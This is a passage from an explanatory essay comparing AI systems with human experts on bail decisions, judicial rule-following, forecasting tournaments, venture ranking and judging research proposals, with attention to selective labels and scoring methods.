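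A decision that depends so heavily on one prediction seems well suited to a comparison with an algorithm, except that the judge's choice determines which outcomes we can observe. The court finds out whether defendants come back only if the judge releases them, so nobody learns what jailed defendants would have done. This is the problem of selective labels, which are outcomes we see only when an earlier decision-maker chose a particular action. The comparison of GPT-5.2 with the PECARN checklist had a similar problem, since it covered only children whom physicians had already chosen to scan.

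An invented example shows how badly this can mislead. A judge sees 1,000 defendants and notices each one's criminal record and whether a relative has come to court in support. An algorithm has only the criminal records.

| Criminal record | Relative in court? | Defendants | Would miss court if released | Judge's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Yes | 400 | 40 (10%) | Release |
| Short | No | 100 | 60 (60%) | Jail |
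| Long | Yes | 200 | 40 (20%) | Release |
| Long | No | 300 | 180 (60%) | Jail |

The judge releases 600 people, and 80 of them miss court. The algorithm learns from these 600, so it predicts that 10% of people with short records will miss court and 20% of people with long ones. If it chose 600 people to release, it would pick all 500 with short records and 100 of those with long records. A naive comparison applies the same percentages to everyone and gets 50 + 20 = 70 missed court dates, so the algorithm seems to beat the judge. Its choices would actually lead to 144, because 100 of the 500 people with short records and 44 of the 100 with long records would miss court.

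The naive comparison fails here because the judge's extra information was useful. If a relative's presence had meant nothing, the estimate of 70 would have been right. We can't tell from data on released defendants alone whether the judge's extra information was useful. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues write in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017) that the classic psychological comparisons of formulas and experts largely ignored this problem, which makes it hard to know how robust the results are.

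### Lenient and strict judges in New York

Kleinberg and colleagues analysed bail decisions about 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges released 73.6% of them, and 15.2% of those released missed a court date. The researchers call missing a court date "crime", so the study's best-known results are about missed court dates rather than burglary or assault.

The researchers trained a statistical model on the released defendants' ages, current charges and past records, then tested it on other cases. The model predicted that the riskiest 1% of defendants had a 62.6% chance of missing court. Judges released nearly half of this group, and 56.3% of those released did miss court. The judges may have misjudged the risk, or they may have known it and thought that jailing these defendants was worse than risking a missed court date, which would be a disagreement about payoffs.

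To find out, Kleinberg and colleagues compared lenient judges with strict ones. Which judge hears a case depends mostly on who is working that day, so judges at the same courthouse see similar defendants, almost as if someone had assigned the cases at random. The comparison has three steps:

1. Take the people whom the most lenient fifth of judges released. These judges released 82.9% of defendants, and the records show which of them missed court.
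2. On paper, jail more of these people, starting with those the model considers riskiest, until the release rate matches that of a stricter group of judges.
3. Count the missed court dates among the people still free, and compare the result with what happened under the stricter judges.

None of these steps requires guessing what a jailed person would have done if released. Compared with the most lenient fifth of judges, the next most lenient fifth jailed an additional 6.6% of defendants and had 9.9% fewer missed court dates. Jailing the same number of people in the order ranked by the model would have reduced missed court dates by 20.1%. Using the model's ranking to jail only an additional 2.8% would have matched the judges' 9.9% reduction.

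So the judges ranked defendants differently from the model and were not just setting a high threshold. If they had agreed with the model's ranking, all the additional people in jail would have come from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third did. This conclusion assumes that the most lenient judges were no better than the others at using information the model lacked, and Kleinberg and colleagues present evidence for this assumption.

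The study's main results required stronger assumptions. If the model made every decision, it would release some people whom the judges jailed, so the researchers filled in the missing outcomes using released defendants with similar recorded characteristics. They estimated that the model could reduce missed court dates by about 25% at the same release rate, or jail about 42% fewer people with the same level of missed court dates.

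Imputation assumes that people in jail would have behaved like similar people who went free, and that assumption was wrong in the invented example. Kleinberg and colleagues found qualitatively similar results even under fairly extreme assumptions about what judges could see and the model couldn't, so the direction of the result is more certain than the exact percentages. In national data on 151,461 felony defendants, where "crime" also included re-arrest, the estimated gains were smaller but still large, at 18.8% less crime or 24.5% fewer people in jail.

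Logistic regression, a much older and simpler statistical method, also beat the judges, although the newer method's gains were 25% larger. The judges already had a recommendation from a six-item checklist, so both methods beat people who had some help from a formula.

Kleinberg and colleagues built a model of the judges' own decisions, which they called the "predicted judge". It released defendants in order, starting with those a judge was most likely to release, and even this model beat the real judges by a wide margin. The judges could see things that were not in the data, such as a defendant's clothes and manner, but this extra information seems to have made their decisions worse on average.

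### When judges overrule an algorithm

The New York estimates assume that courts follow the model, but judges can usually ignore an algorithm's recommendations. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines what happened when judges ignored these recommendations in a large mid-Atlantic city that was among the first to introduce a risk score for bail.

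They compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so that leniency alone would not make a judge look less accurate. To deal with selective labels, they used differences between judges to estimate the rate of misconduct (missing court or being arrested for a new crime) if everyone below a given risk score were released. Suppose that 10% of the people released commit misconduct when judges release 80% of these defendants, and 11% do when judges release 90%. Extending the line suggests a rate of 12% if judges released everybody.

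Overrides increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm. These judges also beat a model of their own decisions, the reverse of what happened in New York. They seem to have noticed what Meehl called "broken legs", unusual facts about a case that justify overriding a statistical prediction.

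The skilled and unskilled judges had similar years of experience and overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for similar-looking defendants, so a court couldn't use seniority or override counts to decide which judges to trust. The two groups seem to have differed in which additional facts they used. In a survey, the skilled judges attached more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and the less skilled judges to demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges also gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses, and they became more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

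*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Imai and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial of a risk score. The judge saw the score's recommendations only in randomly chosen cases, which makes it possible to measure their effect without knowing what each person subject to cash bail would otherwise have done.

Suppose there are 1,000 cases in each group. Without recommendations, the judge releases 700 people without cash bail, of whom 100 cause trouble and 600 don't. With recommendations, the judge releases 720, of whom 95 cause trouble and 625 don't. The cases were divided at random, so both groups should contain about the same number of people who would cause no trouble if released. Releasing 25 more of them therefore means that about 25 fewer face cash bail needlessly. The judge also makes five fewer mistaken releases, so the recommendations prevent about 30 errors.

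In the trial, the recommendations did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. Imai and colleagues also estimated that replacing the judge with either the risk score or a large language model would have made decisions less accurate, though newer language models might do better than the one they tested in 2024.

### Why the bail studies disagree

One possible reason is that the algorithms were different. Kleinberg and colleagues trained theirs on hundreds of thousands of cases from the city where they tested it. A risk score that a court already uses may be a much weaker predictor, and a language model may never have learned from that court's cases.

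The studies also measured different things. Kleinberg and colleagues held the release rate constant, so they compared how well the algorithm and the judges ranked people by risk. Imai and colleagues scored whether each decision was correct, so an algorithm that ranked people well could still do worse than a judge if its threshold was badly chosen. This happened to the AI in the disease-screening example when its threshold was 50%.

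The judges may have differed too. If a court's judge was one of the skilled 10%, we would expect an algorithm working alone to do worse than the judge, as it did in the trial. Angelova and colleagues' results suggest that such judges exist but are uncommon. One trial is therefore not enough reason to dismiss the New York findings, but a court that buys a risk score can't assume it will see the gains estimated for New York.

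### Following the rule or using discretion

Judges spend much of their time applying the law to facts. No later event shows whether such a ruling was right, so experiments usually score it by whether it follows the law. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 US federal judges 50 minutes to decide an invented car-accident case in which the judges had to choose between Kansas and Nebraska law.

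Some of the judges had to decide as if they sat in Wyoming, which has a firm rule that courts apply the law of the place where the accident happened. Others had to decide as if in South Dakota, which has a looser standard and applies the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the case. Klerman and Spamann took that state to be the one where both parties lived. They also varied whether the plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic.

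Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago repeated the experiment with language models in *Silicon Formalism* (2026). Computertrends' *AI jako soudce* reports how often each model followed the law:

| Who decided | Followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout | 50% |

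The French report *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique* notes that the judges did about as well as a coin toss. GPT-5's perfect score covers only one narrow kind of question. On LegalBench, a much broader set of legal reasoning tasks, the best model had an accuracy of 88.56% in October 2026, according to Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology*.

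Two earlier experiments used the same appeal in a war crimes case. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave it to real judges and varied the precedent and the defendant's personal characteristics. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rate at which the judges upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45% between the two defendants. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the case to GPT-4o, whose decisions followed precedent and did not depend on how sympathetic the defendant was.

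In a passage quoted by Norton (2025), a bankruptcy judge, Posner and Saran argue that human judges' "apparent weakness" is really a strength, because judges can depart from a rule when following it would produce a bad result. They add that GPT-4o decided much as law students had, so we should consider it worse than professional judges unless we think students are better judges than professionals.

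The argument about students is weak because it depends on professional experience improving decisions. Angelova and colleagues found no sign of this among bail judges, and most studies of formulas and experts found that experience made little difference. The argument about bad results is stronger. Nobody can write a rule that anticipates every case, and the car-accident experiment is little evidence of what GPT-5 would do if a rule required something cruel.

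The law partly determines whether a judge who departs from the official answer is using discretion or making an error. Wyoming's rule leaves little room for judgement, so a judge who applied the wrong state's law there probably made a mistake. Under South Dakota's standard, the judge has to decide which connection matters most, so reasonable judges could disagree with the official answer.

But the judges in the car-accident case don't seem to have used discretion to reach fairer results. *Law Matters Less Than We Thought* (Spamann and Klerman, 2023) reports that they somewhat favoured plaintiffs but showed no bias toward the more sympathetic side. Those who were supposed to apply South Dakota's modern standard tended to apply the older place-of-accident rule instead, which looks more like habit than flexibility. Some judges also made factual or legal errors, according to *How Do AI 'Judges'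 Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's account of a lecture Posner gave in April 2026.

The war crimes appeal is a better example of possible discretion, since the judges did respond to the defendant as a person. But they discussed precedent and policy in their written reasons and never mentioned the defendant's characteristics. If leniency toward a sympathetic defendant is legitimate, a judge should be willing to defend it openly, because the losing side can't challenge a reason that is missing from the ruling.

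### Counting more than missed court dates

An algorithm that predicts missed court dates well could still make worse decisions than a judge if the public also cares about other results, such as racial equity. The payoffs used to compare their decisions should include those results. Kleinberg and colleagues did not give their model the defendants' race, but race can be correlated with other facts, such as past arrests. They found that a court could use the model to reduce missed court dates and the jail population while lowering the share of Black and Hispanic defendants in jail. This result depends on how the court uses the predictions, so it may not hold for other risk scores.

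Estimates showed that the model would also reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, so its reduction in missed court dates would not come at the expense of public safety. A model trained to predict murder, rape and robbery could have reduced those crimes by 57.3% without jailing more people. A court therefore has to decide what it wants to prevent before it uses a prediction, and the public's priorities may differ from those in New York's law.

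Better predictions also leave open how many people to jail. Jail costs about $30,000 per person a year, and the average stay in New York was about two months, so each detention costs roughly $5,000. If the only benefit is preventing a missed court date, detaining someone with a 15% risk of missing court is worth the money only if preventing one missed date is worth more than about $33,000 ($5,000 ÷ 0.15). Even for the riskiest 1% of defendants, the figure is about $8,900. These figures exclude the defendant's lost freedom, the effect on the family and the damage to later job prospects, which make jail harder to justify.

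Kleinberg and colleagues chose to study bail because the law limits what a judge may consider. They warn against drawing the same conclusions about sentencing, where judges also consider deterrence, retribution and remorse. A model could predict reoffending better than a judge and still recommend worse sentences, because its predictions would not account for most of a sentence's purposes.

Legitimacy, meaning people's reasons to accept a decision even when they lose, is harder to measure. Posner objects that the reasons a language model gives may not be what produced its decision. This is a fair objection, but the war crimes experiment suggests that it also applies to human judges. Posner's other reason for keeping human judges applies even if a model is equally accurate. In a case that could go either way, he said, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

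The importance of legitimacy varies with the dispute. The University of Chicago Law School's account of Posner's lecture raises the possibility that AI will gain ground in private arbitration before it does in the courts. The American Arbitration Association has already developed an AI-driven platform, and such systems could make decisions faster and much cheaper. Two companies that agree in advance to use such a system have accepted its authority in a way that a criminal defendant has not. For the courts, Legal Theory Blog's *Smith, Howard & Edezhath on Charting the Gulf Between Artificial Intelligence and Judging* (2026) describes a proposal for identifying where in the process a court could use high-performing models without violating due process.

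Keeping human judges because the public considers them more legitimate can also harm defendants. A judge may jail people for months who would have been released under a more accurate ranking of risk. A court can reasonably decide that human judgement is worth this harm, but it should first estimate how many people would be jailed this way.

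## Do AI systems forecast better than experts?

Forecasting is the cleanest test of AI systems against people because the outcomes eventually become known, whereas a court never finds out what a jailed defendant would have done if released. On questions that resolve within a few months, the best AI systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters. In a small study, several language models ranked new ventures far better than a crowd of managers did, and the best model probably also beat the best of three investors.

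### Questions that have no answer yet

In a forecasting tournament, the organizers write each question and the rule for settling it before anyone can know the answer. A typical question from early 2026 asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. People and AI systems answer the same questions, and the organizers score them with the same formula. The outcome becomes known regardless of what anyone predicted, so there are no selective labels, and no panel of experts has to agree on the correct answer, as can happen with a diagnosis.

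The answers to forecasting questions can't have leaked into a model's training data, because they don't exist yet. Metaculus (2026), a company that runs forecasting tournaments, cites this as an advantage of FutureEval, its regular comparison of AI systems with people.

Tests on past events are much less reliable. In a backtest, researchers ask a model about something that has already happened and try to keep the outcome from it. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's own research and outside work, a model can't reliably ignore what it learned in training, and a search for old articles can return newer ones. One paper reported that a model narrowly beat the human crowd on 177 past questions, with a Brier score of 0.0934 against 0.0952. But the model was ahead only after the researchers recalibrated its probabilities but not the crowd's, and an informal check on other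 questions failed to reproduce the result.

### How tournament points work

Metaculus bases its points on the logarithmic score, which punishes confident mistakes severely. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains the peer score, which compares a forecaster with everyone else who answered the same question. For a yes-or-no question it is:

peer score = 100 × (ln *p* − average of ln *q*)

Here *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome, and each *q* is the probability another forecaster gave to it. Suppose three people give an event probabilities of 80%, 60% and 40%, and it happens. The logarithms are −0.22, −0.51 and −0.92, so the peer scores are 49, 6 and −55. Peer scores on a question add up to zero, so nobody gains much from a question that everybody finds easy.

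With only two teams, a team's score is 100 times the difference between the natural logarithms of the probabilities the two teams gave to what happened. A 20-point lead is like giving 61% to what happened when the other team gave 50%, and a 0.26-point lead is like giving it 50.13%.

In an ordinary tournament, Metaculus averages each score over the time the question is open, gives a missing forecast a score of zero and ranks entrants by their total scores. Someone who answers every question early and keeps updating therefore beats an equally skilled forecaster with less free time. A spot score removes this advantage by counting only the forecast in place at one set time. Metaculus also hides the crowd's forecast at first on many tournament questions, because entrants could get a decent score by copying it.

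### Bots against professionals

Since 2024, Metaculus has compared ten of its top human forecasters, whom it calls Pros, with a team of the ten best bots. Each bot is an AI system built to enter the tournament, usually one or more language models with tools for searching the news. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. Metaculus picks the bots by their results on questions the Pros don't answer, so a bot can't make the team through luck on the shared questions.

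*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals outscored the bot team by 0.26 points per question in the latest round, a statistical tie. The table shows the bot team's average score against the professionals in each round.

| Round | Bot team's score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
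| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

The last interval follows from Wilson's p-value of 0.935. At either end of the interval, one team would assign a probability of about 53% to the actual outcome when the other assigned 50%. The result therefore makes a large difference in either direction unlikely, at least on questions like these.

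In the spring round, the professionals and the bots answered the same 99 questions, and the result was close. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but Metaculus found that many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The bots did worse on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions and better on numerical ones, although there were too few of each kind to be confident about this.

Individual professionals still do better than individual bots. In the summer round, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, down from nine in the spring. Part of that lead comes from ranking forecasters by total rather than average score. One bot averaged 23.2 points per question in the spring, about as many as the fourth- and fifth-placed professionals, but finished 15th because it answered only 71 of the 99 questions. Combining bots helps only up to a point. A team of all 274 bots in the summer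 lost to the professionals by 12 points because the weak bots outnumbered the strong ones.

The professionals who tied with the AI systems may have used AI themselves, since top forecasters now use language models.

### Winning the Metaculus Cup

In September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The Cup is a seasonal tournament open to people and bots. AI systems also came second and fifth, while people came third and fourth.

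The Cup is weaker evidence of good judgement than the comparison with professionals, because it also rewards forecasting on more questions. In the spring Cup, only 54 of 1,130 people forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, likewise compares these results to exhibition matches.

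AI systems can keep up laborious research, which is useful to anyone who needs forecasts. For one Cup question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in the election board's Amharic documents. For another, it monitored Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. A person could do either, but few would do that much work for one question in a tournament with a $5,000 prize fund.

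### ForecastBench and the superforecasters

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Half of its questions are about data series such as share prices. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, where the price of a bet or the crowd's forecast serves as a probability.

AI systems matched superforecasters on ForecastBench's data questions in May 2026. In July, a system from Cassi AI became the first to rank above them on the market questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. On the combined score, the institute could not statistically distinguish superforecasters from Cassi's system (p = 0.41) or from systems by xAI and Google DeepMind (p = 0.14 to 0.16).

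The human forecasts in this comparison all date from a single day in July 2024, when 39 superforecasters made them. The institute uses a statistical adjustment for question difficulty to compare them with AI forecasts on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, although superforecasters normally do better in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is fair. The institute planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Until then, the Metaculus comparison is better evidence, because its professionals answer new questions every round.

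A larger problem is that ForecastBench shows everyone the market price, including the superforecasters. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked out what a forecaster would score by simply submitting that price. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100, the results for market questions in August 2026 were:

| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
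| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copied the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than copying. None did significantly better after Dominus corrected for running 527 tests, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters each did when tested alone. Testing those two separately is reasonable because other people had singled them out before Dominus's analysis.

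On market questions, Cassi's system and the superforecasters could both see the market price, and they appear to have improved on it by similar, fairly small amounts. That takes skill, since prediction markets are hard to beat, but it is little evidence of how well either would do on a question with no market, such as whether a particular hospital will run short of nurses next winter. In the Metaculus comparison, the bots could not see the professionals' forecasts, so copying doesn't explain the tie.

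Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on US interest rates in which an AI system only matched the market. Superforecasters did better in September 2025, when they gave a rate cut a 100% chance and the market was in the low 90s, but one correct forecast is weak evidence. Under the logarithmic score, going from 92% to 100% gains about 8 points if the cut happens, but the penalty is unlimited if it doesn't.

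### Picking new ventures

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) tested people and language models on a task closer to a business decision. They had to predict which of 30 technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise the most money. All the projects launched after the models' training data ended. The researchers collected every forecast over three days, while fundraising was still under way, and published them before the results were known.

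The models, managers and investors all worked from the same 500-word summaries, which left out the product's name and the money raised so far. Each model compared every pair of the 30 projects in both orders, for a total of 870 comparisons, and the number of wins determined the ranking. The 346 managers made three comparisons each, which the researchers combined into a single crowd ranking. Three investors each ranked all 30 projects on paper and on camera, without AI tools or search engines.

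| Who ranked the projects | Rank correlation with money raised | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 79% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
| 346 managers combined | 0.19 | 56% |
| Worst investor | 0.04 | 52% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead over the managers is very unlikely to be luck (p = 0.001), but its lead over the best investor is less certain (p = 0.063). It was the best of 19 models, and the top scorer in a large group has usually had some luck, so the average model is a safer guide. The average model's correlation was 0.51, still slightly above the best investor's. When Csaszar and colleagues repeated the test on 26 other projects, without human participants, the models' correlations were somewhat lower, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and the GPT-5 models were again among the best.

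The "investors" were business students or recent graduates who had worked in areas such as banking, consulting or venture capital. The managers earned $7.50 for the session, plus a small chance of a bonus. An experienced technology investor might have done better, and would normally have met the founders or tried the product.

Adding human judgement to a model's forecasts often made them worse. Combining Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranking with the best investor's gave a correlation of 0.67, lower than the model's 0.74 but much higher than the investor's 0.45. Combining Gemini's ranking with GPT-5 Mini's instead gave 0.77, a gain small enough to be luck. These combinations were simple averages of finished rankings, so they don't show what happens when a person can read a model's reasoning and challenge it.

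### Fewer questions than there seem to be

The models' 870 comparisons are weaker evidence than 870 independent comparisons would be, because they involve only 30 projects. If one project does unexpectedly well, it affects the results of 58 comparisons. Csaszar and colleagues accounted for this by resampling projects rather than pairs, which is why their margins of error are wide.

Tournament questions can be related too. Suppose 100 questions fall into 20 groups of five, such as five questions about the same war, and the gap between people and bots has a correlation of 0.5 within each group. The 100 questions then provide as much information as 33 unrelated ones, and the confidence interval should be about 1.7 times as wide as it would be for 100 unrelated questions. Metaculus gives related questions less weight in its tournament rankings, but it calculated the intervals in its spring comparison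 as if the 99 questions were independent, so they are probably somewhat too narrow.

People and AI systems can also be equally wrong about a development that affects many questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it then solved one. If both sides say 5%, they get the same score, so they can tie even when both are badly wrong.

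### Short horizons and what-if questions

The Kickstarter projects finished raising money within weeks, and the questions in Metaculus's spring round all resolved between January and May. Researchers have good reason to prefer short-term questions, since they would have to wait 20 years to score a 20-year forecast. But forecasts for next month often depend on the latest news and on how often similar things have happened before. AI systems are very good at finding both, though this information helps less with forecasts of the distant future.

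Decisions also require conditional forecasts, which predict what would happen under each option. A government considering a vaccine mandate, for example, needs to know how many people would die with the mandate and how many without it. Only one of these outcomes will ever be observed, so the other forecast can't be checked; the same problem arises with judges' bail decisions. About a year before the Astral Codex Ten article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute think the systems are still worse at this than top superforecasters, but would not guess how they compare with an average smart person.

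Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. If the economy usually does badly after one party wins, the reason may be that voters turn to that party when the economy is already weak. The institute is studying this with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

### From forecasting to choosing

A forecaster who ranks all the options more accurately may still be worse at picking the top few. Csaszar and colleagues also measured how much money each person's or model's top five projects raised, as a share of what the five highest-raising projects raised. The share was 85% for the managers' combined list and 50% for the best investor's, although the investor's full ranking was much more accurate. Five projects picked at random would average 19%.

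Rank correlation and the top-five measure can give different results because the amounts raised ranged from $10 to $481,926. Rank correlation counts a mistake in ordering two failures as heavily as a mistake of the same size at the top, but someone choosing five projects cares mainly about the few big successes. The most successful project raised about 41% of the top five's total, so no list that missed it could have reached 85%. The managers' win over the investor therefore rests on very few projects, and another sample could easily reverse it. Gemini 2.5 Pro did well on both measures.

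Money raised is only a proxy for an investor's payoff, since a project can raise half a million dollars and never deliver a product.

Betting tests both forecasts and decisions, because a bettor must choose how much to risk. During the 2026 football World Cup, 56 AI agents bet on a prediction market in a contest run by Stair AI (2026), a company that sells tools for auditing agents. The company reports that 68% of the agents would have ended with more money if they had sized their bets to match their own stated probabilities, which suggests that many of them were better at forecasting than at deciding what to bet. In 24% of the bets, an agent bet against the outcome it had judged most likely, though this can be sensible when the odds on an unlikely outcome are generous enough.

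## How can decisions be checked without an agreed right answer?

Researchers can check a forecast against what happened, but they can't check in the same way whether a funder chose the best research proposal. Funders rarely find out what the proposals they rejected would have achieved, and experts often disagree about which ones were good. Researchers therefore compare an AI system's answers with experts' opinions, ask judges which answers they prefer, or look for answers that contradict each other.

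These checks can give very different impressions of AI systems. In 2026 tests, the best language model barely beat chance at predicting which research proposals experts would prefer, while another model designed experiments more efficiently than the best human attempts.

### What 77% agreement means

Suppose two experts each say which of two proposals is better, and they agree 77% of the time. If one proposal in each pair really is better, the experts agree when both are right or both are wrong. If each is right with probability *q* and their mistakes are independent, then:

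*q*² + (1 − *q*)² = 0.77

This gives a *q* of about 0.87. An AI system that matches one of these experts 77% of the time is right about 87% of the time, so it is as good as a single expert. The expert is wrong in about 13% of cases, so a perfect system would match the expert only 87% of the time, and a system that matched every time would be repeating the expert's mistakes.

Shared mistakes make the score harder to interpret. Suppose 20% of the pairs are misleading ones, on which each expert picks the worse proposal 87% of the time. The experts still agree with each other 77% of the time, but each is right in only 72% of all cases. A perfect system would therefore match each expert only 72% of the time and appear worse than the experts. In *Just Ask the Model*, Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues (2026) compared a language model's evaluations of social science papers with those of paid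 experts, and treated the experts' evaluations as a noisy reference rather than as the truth.

A panel's majority vote removes many of the mistakes its members make independently, but not the ones they share. Suppose a panel is right in 90 of 100 cases. A system that is right in all 100 will match the panel in 90. A system that repeats the panel's ten mistakes and makes ten more of its own will also match it in 90, although it is right in only 80. Agreement with the panel therefore can't show that a system is better than the panel. The panel might still learn that it was wrong if the system supplied something the panel could check, such as a calculation.

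### Choosing between research proposals

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether language models can predict which proposals experts prefer in AI safety research, which studies how to prevent harm from advanced AI. They built the test in four steps:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 research questions, most of which came from real proposals for a fellowship at the AI company Anthropic.
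2. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and stated their confidence. Four of them scored each proposal.
3. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.
4. Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence, after the discussion. That researcher's preference became the reference standard.

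They also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs.

Before the discussions, the researchers agreed only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. After the discussions, agreement was 68% for preferences held with strong confidence. This comparison used researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion, so the increase wasn't simply a result of people persuading each other. Estimated agreement was 77% for the final 92 pairs, but these were unusually clear cases. Many ordinary pairs may have no agreed answer for a model to find.

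The 77% is a rough estimate. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so Baig and colleagues combined scores from two different people. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%. A single researcher also supplied the preferred answer for 38 of the 92 pairs, so the test partly measures whether a model shares that person's taste.

Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. About a third of the disagreements came from misreading, confusing text or ignorance of earlier work, which a conversation can often fix. Another 23% came from different expectations about things like how well a technique would work, and experiments might settle some of those. But 21% came from weighing importance, novelty and practicality differently, which is a disagreement about payoffs that no experiment would settle.

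Claude Fable 5 scored highest of the 19 models, at 60%, with a margin of error of about 10 points either way. The top scorer among 19 has probably had some luck, so this is weak evidence that Fable 5 was better than guessing. In a November 2026 rerun by Sarah Wang, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

Models scored low partly because they gave too much credit to proposals that answered the research question closely. The instructions told both researchers and models not to focus on how closely a proposal answered the question. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it matched the researchers on only about a quarter of the other 18. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, models' scores on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points on average. This failure to follow instructions may be easier to fix than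 poor judgement of research.

A reader commenting on *TASTE* objected that neither side had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes to score each batch of 15 proposals, or six minutes each, before discussing them. A funder deciding how to spend four months of someone's time would presumably take longer.

### Letting the experiment decide

*TasteVal* avoids the problem of expert disagreement by measuring results. It sets eight problems in AI development, such as choosing data to train a language model. The model under test describes an experiment in words, and a separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, runs it and reports the results. The model then plans the next experiment, and the cycle repeats until the model has used 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip or 120 hours have passed. A program scores the final result on data the model never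 saw.

The 24 human experts worked under the same limits and with the same coding agent, after 4 to 16 hours of paid reading about the field. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt served as the human baseline. If the baseline took 40 hours of computing to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model was twice as efficient.

On average, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the human baseline (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The interval is wide because results differed greatly between problems. Each attempt cost an average of $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a human expert. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi reports that GPT-6.2 Astra has since taken first place but warns that its score might involve some leakage.

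Opus 5.5's score did not depend on anyone agreeing with it, so this result is much better evidence that a system can exceed experts than a high score on *TASTE* would be. But the problems were deliberately easy to score. In a variant of four of them, models did not know how the program would score their work, and Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the human baseline to 0.54 times. With only four problems, the drop could be due to chance, and the comparison favoured the experts because they had known the scoring method.

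The best human experts were also better at recognizing when an improvement could be due to luck. They measured how much results varied when they repeated the same experiment, and ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. The researchers found no genuinely new components in the 540 model solutions they classified or in the experts' solutions.

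*TasteVal* gives models a problem to solve, whereas *TASTE* has them choose the best proposed project. A model could be very good at finding an efficient way to train a system but poor at judging whether the system is worth training.

### What a preferred review proves

Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard compared AI reviews of unpublished research papers with reviews by well-paid experts. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the study covered 124 manuscripts and 134 human reviews. The human reviews were good by human standards, since 88% of the authors who responded to a survey rated the ones they received as high or very high quality.

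Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same manuscripts. GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, then compared each AI review with the human one twice, with the order swapped, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times. When GPT-5.5 could also read the manuscript, the AI review won at least 132 of the 134 comparisons and the human review won none. Three former journal editors judged ten of the pairs without knowing who had written which review, and they also usually preferred the AI's.

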